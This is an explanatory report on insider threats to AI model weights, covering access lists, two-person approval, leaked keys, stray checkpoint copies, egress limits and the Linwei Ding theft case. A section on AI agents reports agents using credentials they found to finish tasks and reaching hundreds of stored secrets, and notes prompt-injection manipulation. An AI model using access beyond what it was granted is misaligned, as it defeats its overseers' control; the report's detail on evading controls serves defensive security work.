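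Nobody knows the value of p, because companies don't publish how many thefts they have found or how many people could have committed them, and some thefts go undetected. A clean record doesn't prove that p is very low. If p were 0.002, a company that gave 500 people access for three years would still have about a 5 percent chance of having no thefts. Such a record therefore can't firmly rule out values just below 0.002, which are nearly 20 times the illustrative figure. At 0.002, a company that gave 2,000 people access would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one theft within a year.

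This uncertainty may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about cutting the number of people with access down to the low tens. An expert who assumes p is 0.001 would be alarmed that 300 people have access, while one who assumes 0.00001 would see little to gain from reducing that number.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a round of dismissals or a bitter internal dispute could make many people more likely to leak at the same time. If p is 0.001 in one bad year out of ten and zero in the others, its average is still 0.0001. But with 2,000 people, the average yearly risk of at least one leak is about 9 percent instead of 18, because the leaks are concentrated in the bad year. The risk in that year is 86 percent.

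A shorter list could also make each person on it more likely to leak, because recruiters could concentrate their efforts. Even if a cut from 2,000 people to 50 made each of them ten times as likely to leak, the risk would still fall from 18 percent to 5. Reducing the number of people would therefore lower the risk even if the assumptions were wrong by a fairly large amount, although the exact percentages would change.

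### Least privilege and just-in-time access

The effect of least privilege depends on how precisely the company defines each account's task. At SL1, RAND asks only for a few broad roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT, so a company could comply while giving every engineer the same access. At SL2, the security team tracks the permissions of individual people, devices, services and programs, and frequently removes permissions that are no longer needed. Including services and programs is important because no job change or resignation prompts anyone to review a service account.

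Interfaces that make the weights harder to copy can narrow access further. A researcher who adapts a model to a new task mostly needs to send it inputs, receive its outputs and send back signals indicating how the outputs should change. RAND suggests offering these operations as functions that the security team has checked, so that she never opens the weights file.

The functions need careful design. If one returns a single weight at a time, a thief could call it repeatedly until he had them all. RAND also warns against letting users score the model with any formula they choose and see the result. A thief could choose a formula whose score reveals a weight.

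Just-in-time access limits how long a permission lasts. An engineer who needs to investigate a failed run names the run and explains why she needs access. The system checks that she is eligible, gives her access to the relevant files for perhaps four hours, records what she does and then withdraws the permission automatically. RAND includes a looser version at SL3, where everyone must renew their permissions periodically to keep them.

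If 300 people are eligible for just-in-time access and each needs it for five hours a week, only about nine have it at any given moment. An outsider who steals an employee's password will therefore usually find the files closed, and requesting access might expose him. An insider can wait for a task that requires the files, so just-in-time access reduces N much less for patient insiders than for outsiders with stolen passwords. But it also records who opened which files and the reason they gave, and that record may lower p as well.

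An engineer whose run fails overnight can't wait for office hours, so the company needs an emergency route. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of defense may have "break glass" access, which lets certain people directly reach sensitive material, including encryption keys. Some of these people work in legal or other less technical departments and may be easier for an attacker to deceive.

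At SL5, RAND rules out such recovery routes for weights, so anyone who loses the key loses the data. That would be hard to accept on a cluster where urgent repairs are routine. A milder solution is to give the engineer on duty immediate access, alert several colleagues when she uses it and have her explain why the next day. This doesn't delay emergency repairs, although a dishonest engineer could begin copying before anyone reacted to the alert.

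### Approval by a second person

Two-party authorization begins at SL3, where at least two people must approve a change to sensitive code. Setting up a new authorized copy of the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At SL5, nobody may work alone with the system that holds the weights.

The second person helps only if he is likely to stop a bad request. Suppose a reviewer passes a bad request with probability q. A theft now requires someone to attempt it and a reviewer to approve it, so p becomes p times q and the yearly risk becomes:

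1 − (1 − pq)ᴺ

With 2,000 people and p at 0.0001, the risk without a reviewer is 18 percent. If reviewers approve 90 percent of bad requests, the risk is still 16.5 percent. If they approve 5 percent, it falls to about 1 percent. A company with either approval rate could truthfully say that it requires two people for every sensitive action.

Reviewers become more likely to approve a bad request out of habit, because nearly every request is honest. If 2,000 people each make 50 requests a year, reviewers see 100,000 requests. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting theft in a given year, reviewers should expect one attempt every five years, or one bad request in 500,000. Most reviewers will never see one, but they will often hear from colleagues who can't work until a request is approved, so they learn to approve quickly. Requiring a second signature on more actions can make this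 worse, because reviewers then have less time for each request.

A thief may be able to choose who reviews his request. If four colleagues would each approve a bad request 5 percent of the time and a fifth would approve it 90 percent of the time, the average is 22 percent, but a thief who knows the team will ask the fifth. Assigning reviewers at random removes this advantage, but it may send requests to people who don't understand them, so the company needs a pool of reviewers who know the work. The company should also investigate refused requests that look suspicious, since a thief with a 5 percent chance per attempt has a 40 percent chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts.

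Unlike p, q can be measured. The security team can submit 100 realistic bad requests and count how many get through. RAND recommends a similar exercise at SL3, in which an outside team receives employee credentials and tests what an insider could do. The security team's test might show that reviewers refuse obviously bad requests but approve those that mention an urgent deadline, which would be more useful to know than the average approval rate.

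Even a careful reviewer can't stop a change that bypasses review. Code systems often have an override that lets someone submit a change without approval, and a person with direct access to the files can edit them outside the approval system. RAND requires companies to close both routes. At SL4 it also requires a delay, such as 24 hours, before a proposed change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' devices could propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both employees slept.

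### Shared accounts

Research teams often share an account for convenience. A group might run all its training jobs under one name so that anyone can restart a failed job or delete old files, or several administrators might use the same master password. Everyone then has the same working setup, and nobody has to fix permissions when a colleague is away.

Shared accounts make a theft harder to investigate. If the log shows that an account called "pretraining" read a checkpoint at 2:14 a.m., and 40 people know its password, investigators have 40 suspects. They may be able to narrow the list with network addresses or building records, but a thief who connects through a shared server can make that difficult. A potential thief can work this out in advance, so a shared account may also make theft more likely.

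Shared accounts also weaken other controls. When someone leaves the team, the company can't withdraw his access without changing the password for everybody, and it may postpone the change because running jobs depend on the old password. An employee who has his own account and can also use the shared one may be able to make a request under one name and approve it under the other. The log would show two accounts, and the software would treat them as two people.

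RAND prohibits sharing accounts and devices even at SL1, its lowest security level. Developers can keep most of the convenience of shared accounts by giving each person an individual account and adding it to a group that may manage the team's jobs. A colleague can then restart a failed run, and the log records who restarted it. For jobs that need a service account, the system can record both the person who submitted the job and the account that ran it.

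### Keys left in code and notebooks

A valid key usually doesn't show a service who is using it. Researchers know this, but pasting a key into a notebook is the quickest way to get an experiment running. They may forget to remove it, or share the notebook before removing it. Deleting the key from the latest version still leaves it in the earlier versions that code repositories keep.

According to older figures cited by RAND, about 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers uploaded to GitHub, a code-sharing service, contained an unprotected secret such as a key or password. At that rate, if a company's programmers made 2,000 changes a week, about 11 would contain a secret. The rate at AI developers may differ, because GitHub's users are not typical of AI researchers and programmers may be more careful with public code than with code they think only colleagues will see. Toyota and Microsoft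 both suffered breaches after exposing credentials on GitHub.

People outside an AI developer can also expose its models. In July 2025, AI Frontiers reported, a staffer at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI. Such access usually lets someone send questions to a model, which is much less serious than downloading its weights. A rival could still learn what an unreleased model can do or train its own model on the answers. Giving fewer xAI employees access would not have prevented the leak, because the staffer worked for the government.

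An exposed key can undo the benefit of shortening an access list. If one of 50 authorized people leaves a key to the weights in a repository that 2,000 employees can read, up to 2,000 people can take the weights, even though the official list still has 50 names. If each person with access has a 0.01 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year (p = 0.0001), the yearly risk of theft rises from 0.5 percent to as much as 18 percent, depending on how many of the 2,000 could find the key and recognize its use.

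Access to an unimportant system can also lead to access to a more important one. RAND describes an attack on the Sands Hotel in which hackers broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's credentials there and used them to reach the rest of the network. Research clusters contain many test servers, and senior engineers log in to them to help colleagues. To know who can reach the weights, a company has to trace these routes between systems and count everyone who could use them.

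At SL2, RAND requires companies to keep the keys that decrypt weights in a key management system, which stores them securely and checks who asks for them. Companies can do the same with other credentials. A program then requests a temporary key when it starts, so researchers don't need to paste credentials into their notebooks. If the key expires after an hour, a copy found the next day is useless. A thief watching the job as it runs could still use the key to do anything its permissions allow.

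Companies can also scan code for text that looks like a key and block it before it reaches the repository. If a scan finds a key already in the repository, the company should cancel the key as well as delete it, since someone may have made a copy. Canceling a key is easy when only one program uses it, but if dozens of jobs share it, canceling it may stop all of them, which gives the owners a reason to leave it active.

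### AI agents with employees' permissions

AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a task by itself, for example by reading code, editing files and starting jobs. The simplest way to set up an agent is to run it under its user's account, which lets it open every file that employee can open and use any key it finds there. According to AI Frontiers, internal AI systems increasingly have access to developers' code and training infrastructure.

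Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that companies should treat AI systems with access as potential insiders. Martin studies protective security, and Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. They define insider risk as the security risk that comes from trusting people or AI systems with access, and they found that hardly anyone was planning for the risk from AI. An agent can cause harm without a motive if it misunderstands its instructions or an outsider manipulates it through prompt injection. Martin and Mercer think most of the early examples of AI misconduct have explanations other than intentional deceit.

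Broad permissions let an AI agent do more than an assistant that only searches old chats, because the agent can act on what it finds. An agent that finds a forgotten key while investigating a failed job may use it to finish the task. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that AI agents had reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, in an incident that the company described in August 2026 as unintended.

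Agents can also make logs ambiguous, as shared accounts do. If an agent uses Alice's account, the log shows that Alice opened a file, whether she opened it herself, asked the agent to or knew nothing about it. An honest employee could be suspected of something her agent did, while a thief could blame the theft on her agent. Investigators might be able to tell what happened from the agent's own records, if the company kept them and Alice could not edit them.

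A better arrangement gives each agent its own identity, linked to the employee who started it and to the task. The log can then record that an agent opened a file while working for Alice on a particular bug. The agent should also have fewer permissions than Alice. To fix one program, it needs that program's code and test data for a few hours, but not her access to checkpoints. Least privilege is in some ways easier to apply to agents than to people, because an agent has no career to protect and software can issue it new permissions for each task. Alice may still object if the agent keeps stopping to ask for files, and may give it her full access.

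If Alice's agent writes a change and Bob's agent approves it under his name, the system records two people even though neither Alice nor Bob has read the change. Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each pass 5 percent of bad requests would together pass 0.25 percent, but if both always miss the same requests, they would still pass 5 percent. If each of 2,000 people had a 0.01 percent chance of attempting theft in a given year, the yearly risk of theft would be 0.05 percent with independent reviewers and 1 percent if they miss the same requests. A company can use agents to check routine changes and reserve its human reviewers for actions that expose weights or credentials, which would also give those reviewers more time to read each request.

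## Extra copies of model weights

Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", the terabyte or so of weights behind the company's Claude model. But the weights of a model in use rarely exist as a single copy, because researchers and engineers copy them to test, adapt and study the model and to serve it to customers. Each copy has its own location and access list, so a short list and careful reviewers for one copy don't protect the others.

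### The life of a checkpoint

The weights of a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights fill one terabyte at two bytes each. During training, the software saves a checkpoint every hour so that a failed chip doesn't wipe out days of work. Each checkpoint also holds the records the software needs to resume training, which may bring its size to seven terabytes. After 90 days, the run has produced 2,160 checkpoints, or about 15 petabytes. Storing them all would be expensive, so a script deletes most of them. Engineers keep some late checkpoints in case the final one has a fault, and a few early ones for research on how the model learned.

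Other people then start copying the finished model. Developers publish little about what they delete, but a typical path might look like this:

| Stage | Who makes a copy, and why | What may happen to the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training software, to resume after a failure | A script deletes most checkpoints, and engineers keep a selection |
| Evaluation | Testing teams, to compare several checkpoints | It stays so that someone can repeat the test |
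| Fine-tuning | Research and product teams, to adapt the model to a task | Every experiment leaves a new version, and failed ones have no obvious owner |
| Interpretability | Researchers, to study the model's inner workings with their own tools | It stays until the project ends or the disk fills up |
| Compression tests | Engineers, to see whether a smaller version is good enough | They forget the rejected versions, which take up little space |
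| Partner access | A cloud company or early customer, to run the model on its own machines | The developer has to trust the partner to delete it |
| Deployment | Engineers, to serve customers from several data centers | It stays for as long as the model is on sale |
| Backup | Automatic software, to recover from a fire or a mistake | It expires on a schedule, possibly long after someone deletes the original |

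Deleting old copies of model weights is rarely anyone's main job, and it saves little money. Cloud storage commonly costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, so a one-terabyte copy costs about $20 a month. If an engineer deletes a copy that somebody still needs, repeating the fine-tuning might cost $50,000 (an invented figure), which would pay to store that copy for about 200 years. A research team that doesn't count the risk of theft therefore has good reason to keep everything.

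Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry group working toward SL5, said in the talk *Security* that AI developers sometimes still kept copies of weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Even SL2 forbids this.

Developers may have the least control over the copies of the weights used in deployment. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that training tends to run on purpose-built clusters that the developer controls tightly, while a model that serves customers may run on rented chips in shared and distant data centers. The same checkpoint stays there unchanged through millions of requests, so these copies may also last the longest.

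### Why a forgotten copy is still valuable

A copied weights file works exactly as well as the original, and a compressed copy can work nearly as well. If an engineer stores each weight of the invented model in four bits instead of 16, the file shrinks from one terabyte to 250 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. RAND notes that four-bit versions of models perform decently. It also warns that part of a model may be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their components for each word, and a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough.

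An early copy of a model can be more useful to some thieves than the released version. Late in a model's development, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, so a thief who steals a checkpoint from before that stage has no refusals to remove.

Researchers copy a model most when it is new, which is also when a rival would pay most for it. Forgotten copies lose value as better models appear, particularly if anyone can download those models for free. A checkpoint that has sat on a test server for three years may be worth very little.

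### Open releases and leaks

Some developers publish weights on purpose. VentureBeat quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who argue that this counters market concentration, encourages innovation and makes AI more transparent. A company planning an open-weight release can choose the version, test it for dangerous uses and write a license. Once the weights are public, there is no point in guarding particular copies.

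A researcher who sends an unreleased checkpoint to a friend makes the same irreversible decision as a company that publishes a model's weights, but without running the release tests or having the authority to make that decision. He may not see it that way, especially if his employer published its previous model and he expects it to publish this one too.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied for access. In early March someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta tried to get copies taken down, but it could not recall the ones people already had. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran a four-bit version of the smallest model on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk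 of a leak. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July.

Meta's approval process controlled who got the first copies, but not what those people did with them. The later open release limited the lasting damage to Meta, but a company that meant to keep its model closed would not have that option.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and testers noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's closed models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. Other users soon converted the compressed file into a format that allowed further training. Mensch didn't demand the model's removal but suggested that whoever posted it credit Mistral.

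A month earlier, Mistral had deliberately released a different model by posting a download link. The two files would have looked much the same to people downloading them. Mistral's watermark, a hidden mark in the model, could help show where the leaked file came from but could not get it back.

Microsoft's exposure of 38 terabytes of data also began with deliberate sharing. Its AI researchers put a cloud storage link in a GitHub repository to share training data and image-recognition models with the public. They could have limited the link to those files, but it opened the entire storage account, TechTarget reported. The account also held private files, including backups of two employees' workstations, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

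The link began exposing Microsoft data in July 2020, according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*, and would have worked until 2051, according to The Record. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link on June 22, 2023, and told Microsoft, which revoked it. The public learned of the exposure that September, when Fortune (2023) reported Microsoft's statement that the link had exposed no customer data.

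These reports don't mention any theft of a closed model's weights, but the mistake would have exposed such weights just as easily if someone had stored a copy in the same storage account. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told The Record that cases like this were getting harder to monitor because so many development teams share huge amounts of data with colleagues and open-source projects.

### No confirmed theft from a closed frontier model

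No theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of early December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed weight theft up to the end of 2025, and the best-known incidents since then were not weight thefts.

In April 2026 a group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), the group guessed where the model was using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. The group used the model, but neither account describes it copying the weights. Anthropic could shut off such access once it found the route,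 but it could not shut off a stolen copy.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which requires a model's answers but not its weights. OpenAI believed DeepSeek had used the same method. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets.

A breach at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, affected Cursor, Notion and Uber in November 2026. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list it among recent security failures but don't mention any stolen weights. The breach still shows why a developer should care about the security of any outside company that holds a copy of its model.

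A theft of model weights could have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a company may not know how many copies it has.

### Central storage and a register of copies

At SL2, RAND allows researchers to copy weights to another server for their work, but the company must either block copies that break its security rules or search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and customer service, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. The company doesn't use the machines that hold the weights for less secure work or share those machines with other organizations.

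To control extra copies of its model weights, a company needs a register that records each copy's location, owner, purpose and deletion date. On that date, the system can delete the copy unless its owner asks to keep it. This reverses the usual incentive, because keeping a copy now takes more effort than letting it be deleted. The system should warn owners before deleting their copies, or researchers will start hiding copies from it.

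Software can recognize an exact copy of a model's weights by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Fine-tuning or compression changes the fingerprint, which makes unregistered copies harder to find, so a search also has to look for large files and for formats that usually hold weights.

Backups need separate treatment because deleting a file from a server doesn't remove it from last month's backup. A company can encrypt each checkpoint with a separate key and destroy that key when the checkpoint expires, which makes every encrypted backup of that checkpoint unreadable. This won't help if somebody has already saved a decrypted copy.

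Teams can also make fewer full copies. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which might take up a few gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A team could then save 50 experiments as 50 add-ons. A stolen add-on is of little use without the main model, although it may reveal something about the team's methods. Some experiments have to change all the weights, so teams will still need some full copies.

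RAND also suggests honeypots, which are fake targets that set off an alarm when someone opens them. A company could leave a false copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to use. Many experts think honeypots are ineffective, and an insider who knows about one can avoid it.

### Running a model without downloading it

Central storage will frustrate researchers unless they can still use the weights. RAND's checked functions let researchers send inputs to a model and adjust it without opening the weights file, which is enough for much ordinary work. For researchers who need to run their own code, RAND proposes a server that accepts any code and data but releases only a small amount of output. Its examples include a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour and a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher.

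Under a quota of one gigabyte a month, a researcher would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model and about 21 years to take its 250-gigabyte compressed version. The quota is much weaker if researchers work together or a thief takes over their accounts. RAND suggests allowing perhaps 50 accounts, which together could take the compressed version in five months.

RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is ten gigabytes, but 50 accounts using their full quotas would output 600 gigabytes. To stay under the limit, the company would have to give each researcher a much smaller quota or allow far fewer accounts.

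The most flexible arrangement is a room with an isolated network. Researchers can run anything there and see any amount of output, but they can't bring in phones or drives. A person can memorize or write down only a tiny part of a terabyte. RAND considers this setup promising but expensive and hard to expand, and a company would need to keep watching for small hidden devices.

Confidential computing could make stray copies less useful to a thief, because the weights stay encrypted outside the chip's protected area. *AI Security Priorities* explains that hardware in that area can prove which code is running. RAND adds that the protected area must create the encryption key and never release it, run only code that the company has audited and signed, and output only the model's answers.

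Confidential computing suits a customer-facing service that runs the same program all day much better than research, where someone may change the code every hour and would have to wait for approval each time. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but the AI chips available in 2024 did not protect its secure area against physical attacks. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described it as something companies and governments could adopt.

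### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works because weights are large:

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second, it takes 8,000 seconds to send, which is about 2.2 hours. Slower connections stretch this to days or months:

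| Connection speed | 1-terabyte model | 250-gigabyte compressed version | 10-kilobyte insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 0.00008 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 0.008 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 0.08 seconds |

If the security team has a 5 percent chance of detecting a transfer on any given day, it would have about a 99 percent chance of catching someone sending the full model at one megabit per second. The chance would fall to about 69 percent for the compressed version.

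*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, although its main tests used small models. A company should therefore set its limit on outgoing data well below what the original file size would suggest. RAND had already recommended assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

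These measures don't protect an algorithmic insight short enough to email. A network limit also doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a drive, which is why RAND recommends banning digital devices near the weights at SL4.

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as part of a wider security standard. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and does not give the permitted speed. The company's systems can block a transfer if they detect unusual traffic. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before somebody noticed.

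To set up egress limits, Anthropic also had to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems. It may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and it sees the limits as preparation for that.

Experts disagree about whether strict limits are practical. Some told RAND that they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate users. Whether the limits are practical depends partly on what the protected computers do. RAND's example for SL4 is a hardware limit that caps outgoing data across all connections at 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, this allows about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 260 words of plain text. A model that writes 50 words a second for each customer could serve about five customers at a time.

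A popular service needs far more than that. The company could run the model at many sites, each with its own limit. But a thief who could reach all of them might take a different part of the weights from each, so the combined limit matters more than the limit at any one site.

Compressing the text before it leaves would help, because ordinary language usually compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further and proposes keeping the most capable model behind a very strict output limit, where it gives only short answers to questions from a weaker model outside. The weaker model then writes the full reply. Customers would probably lose some quality on long or difficult tasks, because the stronger model would no longer write the text.

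### Research that an egress limit obstructs

Export quotas cause the most obvious difficulty for interpretability researchers, who often record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), which is about 3.3 megabytes per token. A researcher with a quota of one gigabyte a month could export the activations for about 300 tokens, less than a page of text, while many studies need millions of tokens.

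She can avoid most of this by running the analysis beside the weights and exporting only the results, such as a chart that might take up 200 kilobytes. But she then has to know in advance what to measure, and exploratory research often consists of looking through raw data until something odd appears. If she notices something in the chart, she has to run another job instead of opening the data on her own machine. A good remote workspace would let her browse the activations without downloading them, although the images sent to her screen would also count toward the limit.

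Teams that use one model to write training data for another can run into the same problem. A trillion tokens of text take up about four terabytes, four times the size of the invented model. The SL4 limit for a model of that size is 50 gigabytes a year, so exporting the text would take 80 years. The company could train the second model inside the same protected network, but it would then have to bring more people and software into that network.

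Outside safety researchers may lose access if their work requires a full copy of the weights. A developer could invite them to an isolated room or run their code on its own servers, but both give the developer some control over research that is supposed to be independent. Moving a model to a new data center would also take years under a strict network limit, so the developer needs a separate, closely supervised way to transfer it. Having two people carry an encrypted drive would avoid the limit, but the drive would be another copy to register and eventually destroy.

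## Personal devices, personal accounts and job changes

A researcher's laptop is harder to supervise than an encrypted drive that two people carry between data centers, because she takes it home every evening with code, notes and whatever else she needed that day.

Academic researchers rarely keep their work separate from their personal devices and accounts. A doctoral student typically writes code on her own laptop, backs it up to a personal account and takes it to her next job. This lets her work anywhere, keep her tools and answer questions about a paper five years later. If she joins an AI developer, she may keep testing ideas on her home computer, or email herself a notebook because the company's remote login is slow.

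When a company doesn't manage a laptop, it can't confirm that the disk is encrypted, record what the user copies or lock the machine after a theft. A personal cloud account is worse in one respect. When an employee leaves, the company can quickly close his work account, but he can still open everything he uploaded to his personal one.

### Who owns a researcher's work

Universities often claim patents on their employees' inventions, but by custom they usually let academics keep the rights to their papers and teaching notes. After ten years at a university, a researcher can easily feel that a method she invented is hers, and that keeping a copy of it is like keeping a copy of her thesis.

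American employers generally own the code that employees write as part of their jobs, and most technology companies have new staff sign over their future inventions. California law lets employees keep inventions they make in their own time without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business. If an AI researcher thinks of a better training method at home on a Sunday, her employer can probably claim it.

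### Moving between competitors

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time after they leave. Since 2024, its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a researcher can leave one of them and start at another within days.

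The ban probably explains only part of this mobility. The economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in other American technology centers. In other industries, Californians moved no more often than workers elsewhere, although the same law applied to them. Frequent moves help researchers bargain for better pay and help good methods spread. But because moves are so common and nearly all leavers are honest, a security team can learn very little from a resignation.

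Employers elsewhere can use noncompetes to delay an employee's move to a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British staff to noncompetes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. AI methods improve so quickly that much of what a departing employee knows will have lost value by the time she starts her new job.

### Linwei Ding's notes

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. He took notes from his first day, according to The Wire China, which reported on his trial. He kept them in the Notes application on his company laptop, and they included a summary of a self-help book as well as text and screenshots he copied from Google's internal website.

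On May 21, 2022, he converted 129 of these notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he made the last of these uploads on May 2, 2023, and uploaded more than 1,000 files in all. The files contained more than 14,000 pages, and the government identified trade secrets on 2,425 of those pages. The trade secrets covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

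Ding was looking for another job at the time. A recruiter had introduced him to several Chinese companies, and he spoke by video with the chairman of one of them, Rongshu, in the same month as the first upload. In June Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he proposed in a document sent to its staff to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

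Google had most of the controls that a security consultant would ask for. The indictment and the trial testimony together show how he got past them:

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access limited to people whose work required it | Ding's work required it |
| Data-loss prevention software | Copying text into notes removed the author names and folder locations that the software looked for |
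| Logs of file transfers | They recorded the uploads, but Google did not find them until December 2023 |
| Reduced network access for staff in China | Ding still uploaded files from China in December 2023 |
| Alerts when a badge and a login are in different places | An intern scanned his badge in California while he was in China, and Google missed the mismatch |
| Confidentiality agreement and security training | He signed the agreement and copied the files anyway |

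The volume of data helps explain why nobody noticed. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If it had wrongly flagged one in 10,000, analysts would have had 600 false alarms to check every day.

Google's security team caught Ding once, in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had sent 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding said that he wanted the files as evidence of the work he had done and that he had no plans to leave. He didn't mention the thousand earlier files, which were already in Google's logs. He signed a declaration that he had deleted all his copies, and the investigator closed the case.

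He resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned from someone outside the company that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. Its investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google could probably have found the theft three weeks earlier by running that search before it accepted the declaration. The delay mattered because, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he had already signed the declaration by then.

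Ding later told FBI agents that he took the notes only for his career, though the judge kept this interview out of the trial. His explanation is doubtful, since prosecutors also said that he had invented an email address for a Google vice-president and used it to give himself a reference. But an honest colleague with a folder of old notes could truthfully give the same explanation, and an investigator on a video call would have little chance of telling the two apart without the logs.

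### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts but let the theft verdicts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want to make money off the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

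On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

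His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, as MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had offered no evidence that he passed the documents to anyone, and a defense expert doubted that anybody could use them to rebuild Google's system. Sentences for this crime vary widely. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and pleaded guilty to one count, but his case involved technology for detecting missile launches.

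Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description helped Ding in court, but it is worrying that one of the world's best-equipped security teams missed such a theft for 19 months. Ding presented his plans on a stage in Beijing, which a careful thief working for a foreign state would presumably not have done.

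### Accusations at xAI, OpenAI and Apple

Two more recent disputes involve similar accusations, but as far as the public record shows, no court has found that anyone stole anything in either case.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had left for OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and that, when confronted, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. The FBI opened a criminal investigation. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, a lawyer explains that if Li answers questions in the civil case, prosecutors may use his answers, and if he stays silent, xAI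 can ask the court to hold that against him.
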